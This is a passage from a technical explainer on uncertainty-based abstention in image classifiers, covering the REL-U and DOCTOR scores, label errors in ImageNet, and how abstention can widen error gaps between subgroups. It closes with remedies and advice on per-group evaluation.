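The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the errors count. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the average product for dog and cat is 0.10 among errors and 0.02 among correct answers. Their weight before rescaling is then 0.04. If the averages for dog and truck are 0.010 and 0.002, their weight is 0.004. Rescaling these weights to 1 and 0.1 gives the following scores.

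| Prediction | Entropy | REL-U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 dog, 0.20 truck | 0.500 | 0.032 |
| 0.80 dog, 0.20 cat | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| 0.95 dog, 0.05 cat | 0.199 | 0.095 |

REL-U ranks the last prediction as less certain than the first, although its entropy is much lower.

REL-U can't catch every confident error. As the top probability approaches 1, the product of any two different classes' probabilities approaches zero, and so does the score. With two classes there is only one weight, so REL-U ranks images exactly as entropy does. It also needs labelled errors. A network with a 5% error rate makes about 100 errors on 2,000 labelled images, which is reasonable for the 45 pairs in a ten-class problem but very few for the 4,950 pairs among a hundred classes.

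Dadalto and colleagues tested REL-U in 20 settings, which combined two datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), two network designs and five training methods. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the correct answers and measured the share of errors that it also accepted. REL-U had the lowest share in 11 settings and tied for the lowest in three. ODIN, which combines a tuned temperature with a small change to the image, had the lowest share in all four settings that used the LogitNorm training method. DOCTOR, the Gini-based score, had the lowest share in the other two.

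REL-U's gains over DOCTOR varied widely. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, REL-U accepted 18.3% of one network's errors and DOCTOR accepted 21.5%. On the other network, REL-U accepted 14.1% and DOCTOR 14.3%. AUROC was similar across methods, so REL-U's advantage doesn't extend to the whole ranking.

The gap between the methods also depended on tuning. With default settings, DOCTOR was slightly better than REL-U on all four ordinary CIFAR networks. On ImageNet, REL-U accepted 51.7% of the errors and DOCTOR accepted 76.0%, but after calibration REL-U accepted 53.0% and DOCTOR 55.4%. Calibrating the temperature therefore gave DOCTOR most of REL-U's benefit without a matrix of class pairs. The main comparison did not include Shannon entropy.

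### Right answers with high entropy

A photograph of a desk may show a mouse, a keyboard and a telephone. If the network divides its probability among them, the entropy is high, even though any of the three answers would be correct. The original ImageNet labels allow only one answer per image. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

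*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) proposed counting a prediction as correct if it matches any of an image's valid labels. This scoring rule can change whether abstention appears to work, for example when a system classifies 60 photographs of single objects with low entropy and 40 crowded scenes with high entropy.

| Images | Wrong if only the recorded label counts | Wrong if any valid label counts |
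|---|---|---|
| 60 single objects | 3 (5%) | 3 (5%) |
| 40 crowded scenes | 16 (40%) | 2 (5%) |
| All 100 | 19 (19%) | 5 (5%) |

If only the recorded label counts as correct, referring the crowded scenes cuts the error rate from 19% to 5%. If any valid label counts, referring them doesn't lower the error rate, and a person has to review 38 correct answers. The better scoring rule depends on the application. Naming any visible object may be good enough for searching a photo library, but not for a system that must identify the item a customer is selling.

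Relabelling images can change which answers count as errors even when overall accuracy barely changes. On the images that show at least one ImageNet class, EVA-02, an accurate ImageNet classifier, scored 91.33% with the original labels and 91.38% with the new ones. The detailed results of Volkov and colleagues imply that about 1,400 of its roughly 4,170 original errors, or a third, were right answers on images with a wrong label. Since accuracy barely changed, nearly as many answers must have gone from right to wrong. In those cases, EVA-02 gave the original label, which is wrong under the new annotation. The network may have learned the same labelling mistakes from its training images. A score that ranks EVA-02's errors well under one set of labels may therefore do worse under the other.

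Wrong labels are especially common among the images that classifiers get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new annotation to check the errors of public ImageNet classifiers. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all images, 28% of those that a ResNet-50 misclassified and 61% of those that 66 classifiers all misclassified. Only 11% of the images in this last group had a correct label and showed a single labelled object. An operator should check the labels of a network's most confident errors before concluding that it is confidently wrong, especially when using AURC.

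Some confident errors are real mistakes by the model rather than the result of bad labels. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top ImageNet models and found that nearly half were not mistakes, but 40% were obviously wrong. New annotation doesn't settle every case. Guo found that two separate relabellings of ImageNet agreed for only 86% of images on whether the original label was right.

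High entropy is also an unreliable sign that people would find an image ambiguous. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared the uncertainty of eight networks with disagreement between human annotators on CIFAR-10 images and facial expressions, and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55. Koole and colleagues' ensemble did have a higher average entropy on lesions with an indeterminate diagnosis (0.392) than on the ordinary test images (0.160), but these averages don't show how much the entropy values of the two sets overlap.

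### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Confident errors often concentrate in particular groups of images, such as birds on unusual backgrounds. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 bird photographs and then withholds its predictions for the 200 with the highest entropy.

| Background | Images | Wrong, all answered | Accepted after abstention | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 900 | 36 (4%) | 750 | 9 (1.2%) |
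| Unusual | 100 | 40 (40%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) | 800 | 34 (4.25%) |

Overall selective risk falls from 7.6% to 4.25%, while the risk for unusual backgrounds rises from 40% to 50%. An operator who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that abstention had worked.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain how this happens. They give each prediction a signed confidence, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. (They call it the margin, but it isn't the gap between the two highest probabilities.) With two classes, its size is ½ log(m/(1 − m)), where m is the top probability. A threshold of 1 removes every prediction between −1 and 1, which means every top probability below 0.88. If F(t) is the share of predictions with a signed confidence of at most t, the accuracy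 among the answered images is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ))

The table applies this formula to three groups whose signed confidences follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average signed confidence | Accuracy, all answered | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Coverage at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

In the last group, the threshold keeps 45% of the wrong answers but 22% of the right ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls steadily if it starts below. The gap between groups can also widen while accuracy rises in every group, as happens with the first two groups in the table.

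The tests used five datasets, two of them text. Each contains a cue that usually accompanies the right answer and a small group of examples in which it doesn't.

| Dataset and task | Smallest group | Training examples in that group | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 | Fell |
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 | Mixed |
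| CheXpert-device, fluid around the lung | Fluid but no support device | 5,467 of 112,100 | Mixed |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | 2,446 of 269,038 | Mixed |
| MultiNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | Sentences that follow and contain a negation | 1,521 of 206,175 | Rose slowly |

The smallest group usually had the lowest accuracy, but not on MultiNLI, where lowering coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In the X-ray task, patients with fluid but no support device matter most, because doctors may not have diagnosed or treated them yet. Jones and colleagues ranked predictions by top probability, which gives the same order as entropy on the four two-class datasets. Their theory doesn't explain the mixed results on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where the distributions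 were lopsided.

They also compared each system with a reference that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong answers, but accepts the same share of each in every group. In the bird example, the system accepts 766 of 924 right answers and 34 of 76 wrong ones. If it accepted those shares in every group, the error rate for unusual backgrounds would be about 26% instead of 50%. The real systems did substantially worse than this reference on their worst groups.

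The results of Sahoo and colleagues fit this account. The table shows error rates on Waterbirds for a model trained on the LAION image collection. The model classified the birds using either the words "waterbird" and "landbird" or the names of 200 species. Using the species names worked better.

| Descriptions | Target coverage | Overall selective risk | Worst group's selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
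| Two class names | 90% | 37.2% | 73.0% |
| Two class names | 70% | 34.7% | 78.6% |
| Species names | 90% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Species names | 70% | 5.0% | 21.4% |

With the two class names, the model was wrong on most of the worst group, and abstaining on more images raised its error rate on that group further. With the species names, abstaining lowered the error rate for the worst group as well as overall, but the worst group's error rate went from three times the overall rate to more than four times.

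A higher selective risk doesn't necessarily mean more wrong final labels. In the bird example, people review 50 of the 100 images with unusual backgrounds, including 15 that the classifier got wrong. If they label all 50 correctly, the number of wrong labels in that group falls from 40 to 25. An operator should therefore also measure the combined system's accuracy for each group.

### Remedies and evaluation by group

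Jones and colleagues' main remedy is to make the classifier about equally accurate on every group before it abstains. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the network to minimise the highest average loss among the groups. Abstention then improved accuracy in the worst groups on all five datasets, at a rate close to the reference's. But group DRO requires a group label for every training example. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) instead uses high entropy to find training images that the spurious cue doesn't explain. This works only if the network is not overconfident and hasn't memorised wrong labels.

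Changing the score had mixed results. For Sahoo and colleagues' three models with species names, ranking by margin at 80% target coverage left the least-covered Waterbirds group 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Using the largest logit instead reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised overall selective risk by about 2 points. On NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, the largest logit raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. Because accepting images at random would cover every group equally, Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether adding random noise to the margin could do as well as the largest logit. For one of the three models on NICO++, a noisy margin had a coverage gap and an overall error rate at least as low as those of the largest logit.

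An operator who knows each image's group can set a separate threshold for each group. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) analyses the case where the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a group. The system can then accept every case from a group whose error rate is below the limit, and must refer every case from a group above it. In the bird example, with a 5% limit and the true error rates known, the system could accept all 900 images with usual backgrounds and refer the other 100. It would answer 90% of the images instead of 80%, with an error rate of 4%. People would have to review every image in the weaker group, however, and the operator needs enough labelled images from each group to test that group's threshold.

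*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) trains a system that sends each skin image to a clinician or to one of two models, each specialised in one patient subgroup. At 50% coverage, about 70% of the images sent to a model went to the one for the patient's own subgroup. According to the paper, the mismatch in the other 30% is less serious than it sounds because each model also performed adequately on the other subgroup.

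An evaluation should report coverage, selective risk and the number of accepted images for each group. Sahoo and colleagues do not report an error rate for groups with fewer than 25 accepted images, and even 5 errors among 25 images are compatible with a true error rate from about 9% to 39%. Koole and colleagues had only three to six malignant lesions for each of two darker skin types and almost none for the darkest. They found lower entropy on darker skin but attribute this to the lack of malignant cases and warn against interpreting it as equal performance.

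An evaluation by age, sex or hospital alone can also overlook a group in which the classifier misses most positive cases. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for groups of patients on whom a classifier for enlarged hearts performed differently. The classifier's sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the groups discovered, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by recorded patient and image information. Such a search will tend to find some differences by chance, so an operator should confirm them on new images.

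People can also manipulate inputs or models to make the uncertainty ranking misleading. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to abstain on people it would rather not serve.
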